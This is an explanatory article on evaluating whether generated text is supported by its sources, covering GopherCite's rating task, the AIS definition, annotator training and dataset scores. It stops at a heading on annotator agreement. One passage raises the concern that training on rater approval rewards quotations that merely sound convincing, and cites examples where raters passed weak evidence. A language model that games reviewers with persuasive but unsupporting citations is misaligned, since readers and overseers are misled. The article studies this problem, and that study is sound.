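# Measuring whether generated text is supported by its sources: from AIS to FACTS Grounding

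## What GopherCite's raters were asked to judge

Attribution evaluation checks whether a source supports the text that a language model has written. A fluent answer can link to a real page and still make claims that the page doesn't contain. Google researchers have developed much of the methodology for these checks. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework for human raters called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Classifiers that imitate those raters followed, as did a public leaderboard, FACTS Grounding, in 2024. Raters for GopherCite, DeepMind's 2022 question-answering model, used a simpler test. They read an answer and one quotation, then decided whether the quotation showed that the whole answer was true. This is close to what a careful reader wants from a citation, and it is a good standard for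 comparing the other methods.

Widely used products often fail this kind of check. In early 2026, at the request of The New York Times, the startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results, on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The support test covers more text because it applies to every claim in the overview, not just the answer to the question. Oumi sells tools for building AI judges of the kind that produced these figures, and Webb describes a hand check of only 25 accurate overviews. A Google spokesperson objected, in the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*,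 that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Errors in the answer key would distort the 91%, but they would not affect whether a cited page backs a claim.

### Source, evidence and truth

A source is the document, passage or table used to check a text. Evidence is the part of a source offered in support of a claim, and a claim is a statement that can be true or false. Attribution holds when a text conveys nothing beyond what an identified source conveys.

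A statement can be true without being supported by its source. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary with the words "water is odorless" is true but departs from its source. Researchers usually call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality, as the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) does. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that more than 70% of machine-written single-sentence summaries contained material that distorted the article or went beyond it. Most of this material was also false, but some of the additions were true, and pretrained models had the highest share of true additions.

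Sources can also be wrong. One of Google's overviews said that Bob Marley's house became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. According to the Miami Herald, one of the pages behind the answer was a Wikipedia article that contained both years, so a reader who followed the link could have found support for the wrong date.

Computational linguists call the step from a passage to a claim "entailment". Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran the first public contest in recognising it. By their definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the text. For example, "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. The relation runs one way, since nobody could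 infer the visit from the fact that Peugeot makes cars.

This is looser than logical proof. The contest's annotators had to reject a hypothesis if any part of it did not follow from the text, but they could accept an inference that was very probable without being certain. A report that a shootout in May 1993 killed a cardinal entails that he died in 1993, even though in theory he might have lingered into the next year. Annotators could also use common knowledge. One example in the guidelines reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) works only if the reader knows that a country's president is also its citizen. The judgment does not depend on whether the text itself is true. GopherCite's raters were asked a question that looks very similar but differs on this last point.

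### The rating task

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher that was trained to answer questions with a quotation attached. GopherCite sends the question to Google Search, reads text from the resulting pages, writes an answer, and then copies a passage from one page along with the page's title. Software ensures that the quotation contains only text from the page, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the answer. The announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a question about how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. Plain Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, while GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage with the years 1932 and 1980.

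Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the GopherCite paper, explained the design in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). He argued that it makes no sense to show people only an answer to a factual question and ask whether it is right. They also need information they can trust, and in GopherCite the model has to find it.

Raters saw a question with two candidate answers, each shown with its quotation and the title of the quoted page. The researchers hid the page's web address and forbade outside searches because they wanted raters to assess the quotation in isolation. They also warned that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model and might be deliberate lies. Raters marked whether each answer was "plausible" and whether it was "supported". They then chose the better answer or declared a tie, and gave a reason in at least seven words. They had to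 prefer an answer with both marks to one without them. Otherwise they could choose freely, and the researchers suggested considering helpfulness, brevity and natural English.

"Plausible" meant that the answer would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. Off-topic or incoherent replies failed. Truth played no part in it.

The most important judgment was whether an answer was "supported". The definition of that term began, "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." An answer failed if the rater knew it was false, if the rater needed any further information, or if the quotation was irrelevant to the question or the answer. Menick and colleagues print some verdicts that show how raters applied these criteria.

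| Question | Answer | Content of the quotation | Plausible | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which West Yorkshire town on the River Aire has a rugby league team? | Castleford | Castleford is home to a Super League team | Yes | No |
| What is the most famous building in Rennes? | Rennes Cathedral | The cathedral is a Catholic church in Rennes and has been a historic monument since 1906 | Yes | No |
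| Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside? | Because they are the only fruit that does | Strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside | No | Yes |
| What does the sun on Uruguay's flag represent? | The sun god Inti | "This sun" symbolizes the Incan god Inti | Yes | Yes |
| Why are Swiss watches so sought after? | Because they cover the entire price range | Swiss watches cover the entire price range | Yes | Yes |

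To judge the "whole" claim, a rater has to read the answer together with the question, because "Castleford" alone is not a claim. The claim then includes a county and a river that the quotation leaves out. Dagan and his co-organisers had their annotators rewrite each question and its answer as one sentence. GopherCite's raters had to combine the two mentally, and did not always do so with the same result. In the strawberry example, they evidently judged only the answer sentence, which the quotation supports, and used the "plausible" box to reject it as an explanation.

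The ban on further information stops raters from using their own knowledge to make up for a weak quotation. A rater from Yorkshire may be sure of a claim about Castleford, but that certainty does not come from the evidence. Read literally, the ban would exclude even the common knowledge that the entailment guidelines allow, and readers need some of that knowledge to understand any sentence. The page title does count as evidence. In the Uruguay example, the quotation opens with "This sun" and mentions the flag a little later, but the title names the country's flag, so the rater knows immediately which sun is meant.

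Raters had to fail an answer they knew to be false, even if the quotation clearly backed it. This rule makes "supported" different from entailment, and it means that two raters who both follow the instructions can disagree because one of them knows more. It also conflicts with another line in the instructions, where the researchers describe the evidence as always coming from Wikipedia and add, "assume that Wikipedia is always correct". A rater who spots an error in Wikipedia is told both to trust the page and to fail the answer. That description of the evidence also didn't match the system, since the best-scoring versions of GopherCite quoted from pages all over the web.

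The word "convince" is also a concern, because the model writes its answer first, picks the quotation afterwards, and is rewarded in training for evidence that people accept. In the Swiss watch example, the quotation confirms the price range but doesn't explain why anyone wants the watches, so it doesn't support the "because" in the answer. The majority of raters still passed it. The example was selected at random, and other randomly selected examples also received generous verdicts. In one, a page about water moving in toilet bowls has "most likely due to", but the answer drops the hedge and has "because of". In another, a salmon seller's description of its own fish is used as evidence for where wild sockeye comes from in general. When the interviewer in AXRP worried that such training rewards convincing-sounding evidence, Irving replied that "there's no sense in which one quote is enough".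 The paper was meant to isolate the skill of giving one quotation, and later work was meant to add several quotations and an adversary's counter-quotations.

### The raters

DeepMind recruited its raters on a crowdsourcing platform and restricted the pool to people in the United Kingdom with English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. To qualify, candidates also had to reach 85% agreement with the researchers on which answer was better, according to the body of Menick and colleagues' paper; the appendix adds the same requirement for the "supported" and "plausible" verdicts. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and 24 people passed. Three more rounds brought the pool of "super raters" to 113.

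About one in four people passed. Some of those who failed were surely careless. Picking the better answer is also partly a matter of taste, so others may have cared about different things. But the low pass rate also suggests that the written definition alone was not enough to make people interpret it as the researchers did. The super raters' verdicts come from people selected because they shared the researchers' interpretation, and 20 comparisons is a small number for establishing that someone shares it.

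Super raters supplied all the human ratings for training and also judged the test answers for Natural Questions, a dataset of queries that people typed into Google. Three of them rated each answer, and the majority decided. For ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the researchers opened the work to new raters, who only had to get three of four easy practice items right. Six people rated each of those answers, in case some failed the practice items, and a tied vote counted against the answer. Because rater selection differed and voting differed slightly, a gap between the scores on the two datasets does not reflect difficulty alone.

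The paper doesn't report how often raters agreed with one another on whether an answer was "supported". The 85% bar measures only their agreement with the researchers on a small set at entry. The results also don't distinguish two-to-one votes from unanimous ones, so readers can't tell how contested the verdicts on the test answers were.

### The scores

The main measure is the share of questions for which the majority of raters found the answer both plausible and supported. On 115 questions from Natural Questions, the best version of GopherCite scored 80.0% (92 answers). The human baseline scored 83.5% (96 answers) and consisted of the dataset's own reference answers, each paired with the Wikipedia passage that an annotator had chosen as containing the answer. The four-question difference is well within the margin of error, which Menick and colleagues compute with the usual formula for a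 proportion, *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.80 and *n* = 115, this gives ±6.1 points at 90% confidence. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for uncertainty in the ratings.

Raters rejected about one in six human reference answers, so 100% was not a realistic maximum score. To pass, an answer had to be judged both plausible and supported. On this dataset, raters found roughly 90% of GopherCite's answers plausible, so lack of support was the main reason answers failed.

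On 121 ELI5 items, the best version scored 66.9% (±7.0). These answers are longer explanations, with more claims that need support. Both test sets are selective. The researchers kept 307 Natural Questions items that did not overlap with the training data, then reported on the 115 for which raters had judged an answer from every system. From ELI5 they kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, and they acknowledge that this favours well-posed questions answerable with a citation.

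To check whether raters were reading the quotations or ticking "supported" whenever an answer looked right, the researchers kept the correct reference answers and swapped the evidence. With a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, the score fell from 83.5% to 3.5%, or four answers out of 115. Some articles are so short that a random sentence will occasionally support the answer. The article's first sentence scored 19.1%, which Menick and colleagues attribute to how easy many of the questions are. The sentence whose wording was closest to the question and answer together scored 51.3%. Since the answers were the same throughout, the quotations must account for the drop.

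This is good evidence that raters did not accept answers just because they knew them to be correct. Because random sentences are easy to reject, it is weaker evidence about how raters handled near misses, such as the watches example, where the quotation is on the right subject but falls one step short of supporting the answer.

The 80% figure is also easy to misread as a measure of accuracy. In their announcement, Menick and colleagues wrote that, according to participants, GopherCite answers fact-seeking questions "correctly" and with satisfactory evidence about 80% of the time, but nobody had checked whether those answers were true. Irving told AXRP that he did not think the team had computed a good estimate of how many supported and plausible answers were actually correct, though he believed false ones were quite infrequent. The team's own test on trick questions showed that the share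 of answers rated supported and plausible can differ widely from the share that are correct.

### A model trained on the verdicts

People cannot rate every answer, so DeepMind trained a second model to predict their verdicts. This reward model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of Gopher, scores an answer and its quotation, given the question. DeepMind trained it on 33,242 pairs of responses, mainly to predict which response people had preferred, but also to predict whether a response was both supported and plausible. The training loss was the average of the errors on the two tasks.

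The researchers gave the reward model only the quotation from the source page because they wanted it to have the same information as the human raters, so it could not learn to reward an answer for something elsewhere on the page.

The researchers built 5,817 of its example pairs, more than a sixth, from FEVER instead of collecting them from raters. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which human labellers had marked whether Wikipedia passages supported or refuted a claim. Some of these pairs showed the same answer twice, once with its real quotation and once with a fake one made of random sentences. As in the sense checks, only the evidence differs, so a model can't tell the two apart from the answer alone. The researchers rated 50 of the constructed pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic label on 87%.

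The reward model imitated the raters well enough to account for much of the headline result. When the system used Google's search results and gave the first answer it produced, before any reinforcement learning, raters passed 50.4% of its answers on Natural Questions. When it produced 64 answers and the reward model chose among them, raters passed 80.0%. The system could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, raters passed more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5.

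A model was already being used in place of the rater in 2022, but it judged from the same limited evidence. GopherCite's raters had to decide whether one quotation, without outside help, convinced them that the whole answer was true. Later measures show the judge a whole document or table, use a classifier that doesn't assess whether the document is correct, or ask a general-purpose language model for the verdict.

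## Defining support: the AIS "according to" test

Before AIS, researchers who had people check generated text against its source did not agree on what to ask. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* had raters mark words and phrases as faithful to the article, distortions of it or additions to it. *FEQA* (2020) had crowdworkers judge single sentences, first for grammar and then for faithfulness, because workers in a pilot could not agree on nonsense such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3". *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) gave annotators a list of seven types of factual error to work from. The later *FRSUM* (2022) started from the same seven types but merged three that seldom appeared.

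These choices can change which system looks better. In the word-marking study, one summarizer added unsupported material to slightly fewer summaries than another (63.3% against 64.1%), but raters marked many more of its words as unsupported additions (12,075 against 9,302).

Rashkin and colleagues complained that human evaluations varied from paper to paper, that researchers used terms inconsistently, and that others could not get instructions detailed enough to repeat the work. They found the FEQA procedure closest to what they wanted. It told annotators to mark a sentence unfaithful if the source did not express "the information conveyed by the sentence", but nobody had defined what a sentence conveys. AIS supplies a definition meant to work for conversations, summaries and descriptions of tables.

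### A sentence that stands alone

The definition begins with the simplest kind of text, a "standalone proposition", which is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once a time is specified. One of the paper's examples is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". "He was 25 years old" is not a standalone proposition, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" isn't one either, because the reader can't tell which point in his life it refers to.

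"George Harrison died over 15 years ago" does qualify, although its truth depends on when someone reads it. Harrison died in November 2001, so the sentence was false in 2010 and true in 2021. AIS therefore applies to a pair (*s*, *t*) of a sentence and a time. Rashkin and colleagues assume that time is the only thing outside the text that affects its meaning, as if two strangers were exchanging typed messages.

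The system must also supply a source. In the paper's notation, *K* is a body of material such as Wikipedia, and *P* is the set of parts of *K* that the system supplies with its sentence. *P* might be one paragraph, several paragraphs or some entries in a database. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer reading *s* at time *t* would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

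Suppose *P* is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but a reader can work out that he turned 25 in February 1968 and was still 25 that November. It is reasonable to say that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out, so the sentence passes.

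The definition relies on an ordinary person's judgment, despite its formal appearance. The "generic hearer" is an imagined typical speaker of the language, not a logician, and whoever runs the evaluation decides how confident that hearer must be. Two teams could therefore follow the definition but require different levels of confidence.

### A sentence in a conversation

Most replies in a conversation are not standalone propositions. In the paper's main example, a user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system names *Wonderwall Music* and its release date. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". A reader needs the earlier turns to understand this reply and check it.

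Rashkin and colleagues therefore test the reply's explicature, a sentence that means the same thing as the reply but makes sense without the conversation. Here it is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If the system had replied only "25 years old", the explicature would be the same, so even a fragment can be checked.

The context *c* consists of the time *t* and the linguistic context *c*ₗ, which is every earlier sentence from either speaker. *E*(*c*, *s*) is the explicature of sentence *s* in that context. It is strictly a set, because people can word the same meaning in many ways, but the test can use any member. If the meaning of *s* is unclear even in context, *s* is uninterpretable and *E*(*c*, *s*) = NULL.

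A sentence in context is AIS only if it meets all four of these conditions:

| Condition | In symbols | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The system provides a source with the sentence | The system gives *P*, a set of parts of *K* | "He was 25 years old", with no source |
| The sentence is interpretable in context | *E*(*c*, *s*) ≠ NULL | "The band was The Beatles", when nobody has mentioned a band |
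| The explicature is a standalone proposition | *E*(*c*, *s*) is a declarative sentence, interpretable given *t* | "Have you heard that album?" |
| The source supports the explicature | A generic hearer affirms "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)" at time *t* | "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles", with the Wikipedia paragraph as *P* |

The last reply fails because the paragraph describes the album as Harrison's own debut and gives no dates for the other Beatles' records. The question about having heard the album also fails because, although its explicature is clear, it makes no statement that a source could support. Rashkin and colleagues leave such cases to future work and suggest that evaluators might check what a question presupposes.

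AIS raters judge interpretability before attribution because a reader who can't tell what a sentence claims can't say whether a source backs the claim. They judge interpretability before they see the source, since a charitable reader would use the source to guess what an unclear sentence was supposed to mean.

The idea of rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone comes from earlier work at Google, *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki et al., 2021), in which annotators tried to do this for thousands of sentences from Wikipedia. Only about 30% made sense alone without editing. Annotators could repair most of the others with small changes, but they gave up on roughly one in ten, often because the sentence depended too heavily on the ones before it. In a pilot study, news and fiction were even harder to rewrite this way.

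Annotators also produced different rewrites of the same sentence. Given a sentence about where "the competition" took place, one annotator replaced those words with "American Baking Competition". Another used the name and added that it was a reality competition television series. This addition helps a reader, but it is a new claim that a source might not support even if it supports the original sentence. AIS raters do this rewriting in their heads, so a disagreement about what a sentence means can look like a disagreement about whether the source supports it.

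### What AIS does not measure

AIS measures whether a source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. If the Wikipedia paragraph mistakenly gave Harrison's birth year as 1944, the reply "he was 24" would pass and the correct reply, 25, would fail. The reliability of the source does not affect the result either, so a gossip site and an encyclopedia count equally.

AIS does not measure relevance either. A system asked for Harrison's age could reply that he was an English musician, and the paragraph would support it. Copying is a safe strategy, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of ways to trace the data behind language models, notes that systems designed to quote their documents verbatim get higher AIS scores.

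Rashkin and colleagues made these omissions deliberately. To avoid absolute judgments about factuality, they treat the source as a reference and expect system designers to choose trustworthy sources. Evaluators can measure source quality separately and combine that measurement with the AIS result. Rashkin and colleagues propose the same for relevance, fluency and repetition.

There are good practical reasons for this separation. A rater needs only the text and the source, so a Beatles expert and someone who has never heard of Harrison should be able to reach the same verdict. GopherCite's raters could not rely on the text and source alone, because they had to fail answers they knew to be false. Separate scores also help to locate faults. If a system gives false answers that its sources support, its designers need better sources, whereas answers that depart from correct sources show a problem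 in how the system writes.

An AIS score alone is little help in deciding whether to believe an answer. Factual correctness has to be measured separately, and Rashkin and colleagues put methods for doing so outside the scope of their paper. Researchers have largely kept the division anyway. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, treats attribution as separate from factual correctness, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) still cites AIS as the formal account of source support.

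### How strict is strict?

Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to apply the test "strictly, without making further assumptions beyond what is conveyed in the text". Every part of the output must follow directly from the source. Two invented examples in the paper show how hard this rule is to apply.

One inference is Harrison's age, which takes a simple subtraction. The paper explicitly allows arithmetic and other reasoning that combines several facts. A less obvious inference is that "his album" means Harrison's album, which readers make partly because George is usually a man's name and musicians release albums. Rashkin and colleagues use this same sentence as their model of an attributable one, so "strictly" can't mean that raters must set aside everything they know about the world.

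The other example concerns *The Lord of the Rings*. The source gives running times of 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the full trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the rater also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which the source does not say. The rater must also assume that the second and third figures are for the theatrical editions, because the source specifies the edition only for the first.

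The paper lists this as a difficult case and gives no verdict. Under the instruction, the addition seems acceptable but the assumption about editions does not. Knowing which films belong to the trilogy is a borderline case, since only some people would consider it common knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues accept that human annotators differ in culture and expertise, and that some of this variation is unavoidable.

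Annotators must also reject an output that misrepresents the source through misleading wording, missing context or even a slight change of detail. This follows from the "according to" test, because writing "according to the article" makes a claim about what the article conveys. A distorted summary makes that claim false even if its individual facts appear in the article.

Choi and colleagues use a Wikipedia paragraph that lists Croatia's appearances at the football World Cup, beginning in 1998, and explains that Croatia was part of Yugoslavia from 1930 to 1990. A summary could state that Croatia "did not appear at a single World Cup between 1930 and 1990". The paragraph supports those words, but an AIS rater should reject the summary because it omits the explanation. Without that explanation, a reader would probably conclude that a Croatian team kept failing to qualify, when no independent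 country existed to send one.

The formal definition would be less likely to catch misleading wording, because an explicature preserves only truth-conditional meaning, the conditions under which a sentence would be true. It excludes implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating. Choi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and is told that the team's best result was losing the 2018 final. The explicature covers the lost final, but the answer to the question, "no", is an implicature. On a literal reading of the definition, only the statement about the final needs support. The written instructions are therefore more demanding than the formula, because wording usually misleads through what it suggests.

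### Rating each sentence or the whole output

The formal definition covers one sentence at a time. Rashkin and colleagues expect it to extend easily to several sentences, but they don't write out the extension. They also consider rating an entire output in one judgment, which is simpler and avoids dividing the text into sentences, but doesn't show where a fault is. They say the choice depends on the application. In their own studies they had annotators rate whole outputs, reasoning that one unsupported phrase makes the whole output unattributable.

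Their reason for judging the output as a whole is not conclusive, because evaluators could rate each sentence separately and fail the output if any failed. The better reason is that sentences can each be attributable and still mislead when put together.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test set around this problem in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who later breaks up with him and goes out with John. A second version has the same events but puts the outing with John first, which makes it appear to have provoked the violence. To produce such texts in bulk, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini divide summaries of books and television episodes into events. They shuffled the events and had the model write them up as though each followed the last. In the hardest cases, they reversed the order of only 5% to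 15% of all pairs of events.

They then tested automatic evaluators on 1,303 source texts. Their measure is the chance that an evaluator scores a faithful summary above a misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore, which breaks a text into small facts and checks each one, scored 50.45% with GPT-4o mini as the checker. The same model scored 64.23% when it judged each summary as a whole.

This comparison favours judging the whole, since the model was the same in both conditions. But 64.23% was also the best result of any evaluator tested, so a judge that sees the whole text can still miss the problem. The models were small or mid-sized, and stronger ones may do better. Zheng and colleagues constructed these texts to deceive, so the results don't show how often ordinary generated text misleads in this way.

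Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a related problem in text that models wrote without any such shuffling. Models sometimes merge facts about different people or things with the same name into one paragraph. Each fact is supported by some source, but the paragraph as a whole describes no real person or thing. When Chiang and Lee adapted FActScore to account for ambiguous names, the scores of four widely used open models fell by more than 10%.

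Even when raters work sentence by sentence, explicatures can help them catch text that merges two people with the same name. If a paragraph has been about one person, the explicature of its next sentence must be about that person too, so a source about a namesake won't support it. Explicatures are less useful for catching a misleading order of events, which may not appear in the truth-conditional meaning of any single sentence.

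Whole-output rating also penalizes length. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a single sentence passes 95% of the time but a 20-sentence output only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A long report with one small slip gets the same verdict as a report that is wrong throughout. This makes sentence-level scoring attractive for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a system that pairs every citation in such a report with the claim it accompanies and scores each pair independently. The method can handle thousands of cited pages and identify faulty citations, but a report that arranges well-supported findings in a misleading order could still get full marks.

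## Collecting human ratings of attribution

Rashkin and colleagues turned their definition into a task for people with no background in linguistics. Raters never see the formulas. They answer two yes-or-no questions about a piece of generated text and see the source only after answering the first.

### Two questions in a fixed order

The rater first decides whether all of the information in the text is interpretable. If the text is a reply in a conversation, the rater can read the earlier turns. If it is a summary or a description of a table, the rater sees only the text itself. If the rater answers "no", the item ends. If the rater answers "yes", the rater sees the source and decides whether it fully supports all of the information. A single unsupported detail makes the text fail. In a training example, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened and the response gives "late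 1904", so the correct verdict is "not fully attributable".

Raters first see the text without its source, so that they judge whether it is clear on its own. For example, one summary reports that seismologists put "the magnitude" at 7.9 without mentioning an earthquake or a place. Raters should reject it as unclear, but someone who had just read the source article about the Kathmandu earthquake would probably fill in the missing words without noticing. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial to keeping raters strict.

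Raters can also flag an item instead of judging it when part of it is missing, the text is garbled, the source is too short to show what it is about, or only an expert could follow the source. A flag takes the item out of that rater's queue, but other raters may still judge it. The rule about expert knowledge removes difficult material from the results. One example in the instructions is a table of reactions from the Krebs cycle, a part of cell metabolism. AIS scores collected this way are therefore weak evidence about how a system handles medical or technical sources.

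Five people rate each item, and the majority verdict counts. This guards well against careless slips. If each rater were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. But a majority can't correct a mistake that most raters share, and the verdict hides how close the vote was. Three of five raters failed a response about an award won by Ann Veneman, a former US official, because the source called her only "she" and "veneman". All five failed a response about the band The Verve that only repeated an earlier turn of the conversation. Each counts as one failure. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that researchers who use AIS might separate unanimous verdicts from split ones.

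### Training the annotators

Nine annotators worked full-time in Hyderabad, India, with a project manager. All nine were native speakers of Indian English. The Google researchers trained this small permanent group, whereas DeepMind had found GopherCite's raters by screening a large crowd.

Training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which annotators had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers used these justifications to see how annotators had reached wrong answers, then gave them feedback and revised the instructions. They also checked some of the later ratings for persistent errors. Annotators kept a list of hard cases, and the researchers ruled on these and added the recurring ones to the guidelines. The annotators learned to rate conversations first, then summaries and tables.

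Annotators found it difficult to ignore qualities other than attribution. In one conversation, the user asks when the British Invasion in music happened, and the system replies with a list of bands that led it. The source supports the list, so the annotators rated the reply attributable, as the instructions required, even though it doesn't answer the question.

A project lead from the annotators' team audited samples of the ratings and judged 99% of them good for conversations, 98% for summaries and 96% for tables. The samples covered 4% of conversation ratings, 7% of summary ratings and 26% of table ratings, and Rashkin and colleagues consider the table figure the most representative. For summaries, quality rose from 67% in the first batch to 100% by the fourth. The annotators may have improved with practice, but the 67% is based on about five ratings. An auditor from the same team also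 can't detect a habit the whole team shares.

The annotators became much faster with practice.

| Stage | Conversations | Summaries | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, with written justifications | 375 seconds | 687 seconds | 325 seconds |
| Start of the main work | 137 seconds | 308 seconds | 238 seconds |
| End of the main work | 73 seconds | 264 seconds | 194 seconds |

Much of the first drop came from raters no longer having to type justifications. Summaries remained slow to rate because raters had to read a whole news article. At the final speeds, rating 200 items five times each takes about 20 hours for conversations and 73 hours for summaries. A developer comparing ten versions of a summarizer would need more than 700 hours of rating, plus training time.

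### Four datasets

Rashkin and colleagues tried the procedure on four datasets, with 200 examples for each model. They chose models of different kinds, including some likely to do badly, to see whether the ratings would show the expected differences.

QReCC is a collection of conversations in which a user asks a series of questions. The researchers tested several versions of T5, a Google language model, some of them fine-tuned (trained further) on QReCC. They gave the model the passage that contained the answer, so it did not have to search for it. As a check on the measure, they also fine-tuned versions that replied without seeing the passage, and raters still compared those replies with it. Raters judged 22% to 25% of the interpretable replies from these versions attributable, compared with 87% to 88% for the fine-tuned versions that saw the passage.

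This check resembles one in which DeepMind swapped GopherCite's quotations, except that here the answers change and the evidence stays the same. The resulting errors are a little closer to ordinary ones, because a model that hasn't seen the passage can still write something on the right subject.

The summaries came from CNN/DM, a dataset of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A system called MatchSum, which only copies sentences out of the article, scored 99.4%. BigBird, which writes its own sentences, scored 87.2%. A copied sentence should nearly always be attributable, so a much lower score for MatchSum would have cast doubt on the raters. But copying did not guarantee a clear summary, since raters found 10% of MatchSum's summaries uninterpretable, the same share as for BigBird.

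In Wizard of Wikipedia, one person chats with another who can consult Wikipedia. The researchers again gave each system the relevant sentence. An ordinary fine-tuned T5 scored 39.8%, and a version that an earlier Google project had trained to stay close to its source scored 92.4%. The task in the fourth dataset, ToTTo, is to describe highlighted table cells in one sentence. The models scored similarly on it, between 85.1% and 88.6%.

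### A percentage of a percentage

The AIS score leaves out every text that raters found uninterpretable. Raters could interpret only 43.0% of replies from the small T5 model without fine-tuning. For example, when asked how the members of a band had met, the model answered "ginger". Raters judged 82.6% of the interpretable replies attributable, so 35.5% of all replies (0.430 × 0.826) were both interpretable and attributable.

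The fine-tuned version of the same model has an AIS score of 87.9%, only about five points higher. The difference is not statistically significant, so the two models look nearly equal on AIS scores alone. But raters could interpret 99.0% of the fine-tuned model's replies, so 87.0% of all its replies passed both questions.

The table gives both percentages for some of the texts in the study, with their product in the last column.

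| Dataset | Text | Interpretable | AIS, among interpretable | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Small T5, not fine-tuned | 43.0% | 82.6% | 35.5% |
| QReCC | Small T5, fine-tuned, no passage | 57.8% | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| QReCC | Small T5, fine-tuned, with passage | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87.0% |
| QReCC | Human reference | 99.0% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 trained to follow its source | 99.5% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
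| Wizard of Wikipedia | Human reference | 100.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| CNN/DM | MatchSum | 90.0% | 99.4% | 89.5% |
| CNN/DM | Human reference | 86.0% | 54.1% | 46.5% |
| ToTTo | ByT5-Base | 78.9% | 88.5% | 69.8% |
| ToTTo | T5-XL | 89.4% | 85.1% | 76.1% |

Leaving out the uninterpretable texts can reverse a ranking. On ToTTo, ByT5-Base has a higher AIS score than T5-XL, but a smaller share of its descriptions passed both questions. Reporting the two stages separately is useful because a developer would fix garbled sentences and invented facts in different ways. The product of the two rates shows how often a system produces usable, supported text. It is also the better figure to compare with GopherCite's 80%, which counted every test question.

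### Why human-written text scored badly

People wrote the reference texts in all four datasets, and researchers normally treat these texts as the correct output. Wizard of Wikipedia's references scored lowest, at 15.6%. The CNN/DM references scored 54.1%, far below any of the three summarizers.

The people who wrote the texts had a different task from the raters. Wizard of Wikipedia asked crowdworkers to be engaging as well as informative, and let them use the Wikipedia text as they liked. In one example, a speaker born in Kentucky asks whether the other person has ever been there. The other person answers that their parents come from Kentucky and that they have visited a few times. The answer is friendly and natural, but the source sentence is about where Kentucky is and doesn't support it.

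The CNN/DM references are highlights that journalists wrote to accompany their articles. Rashkin and colleagues found that these sometimes refer to a headline or picture, or rely on what regular readers already know. For example, one article reports that Blackpool, an English football club, wants to sign an Austrian defender. The highlights add that Blackpool is bottom of its division. The article indicates that the club will probably be relegated but doesn't give its position, which a sports reader would have known.

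Some failures were much smaller. One reference answer in QReCC dates the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but its source, a passage about Liverpool football club's anthem, mentions the musical without giving the year. Whoever wrote the answer may have seen the date on another page.

A reference with a low score can still be correct, but a model trained to imitate the CNN/DM highlights also learns to add facts that the article lacks. Older automatic measures that score text by its similarity to the reference will reward some of those additions.

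### How well the annotators agreed

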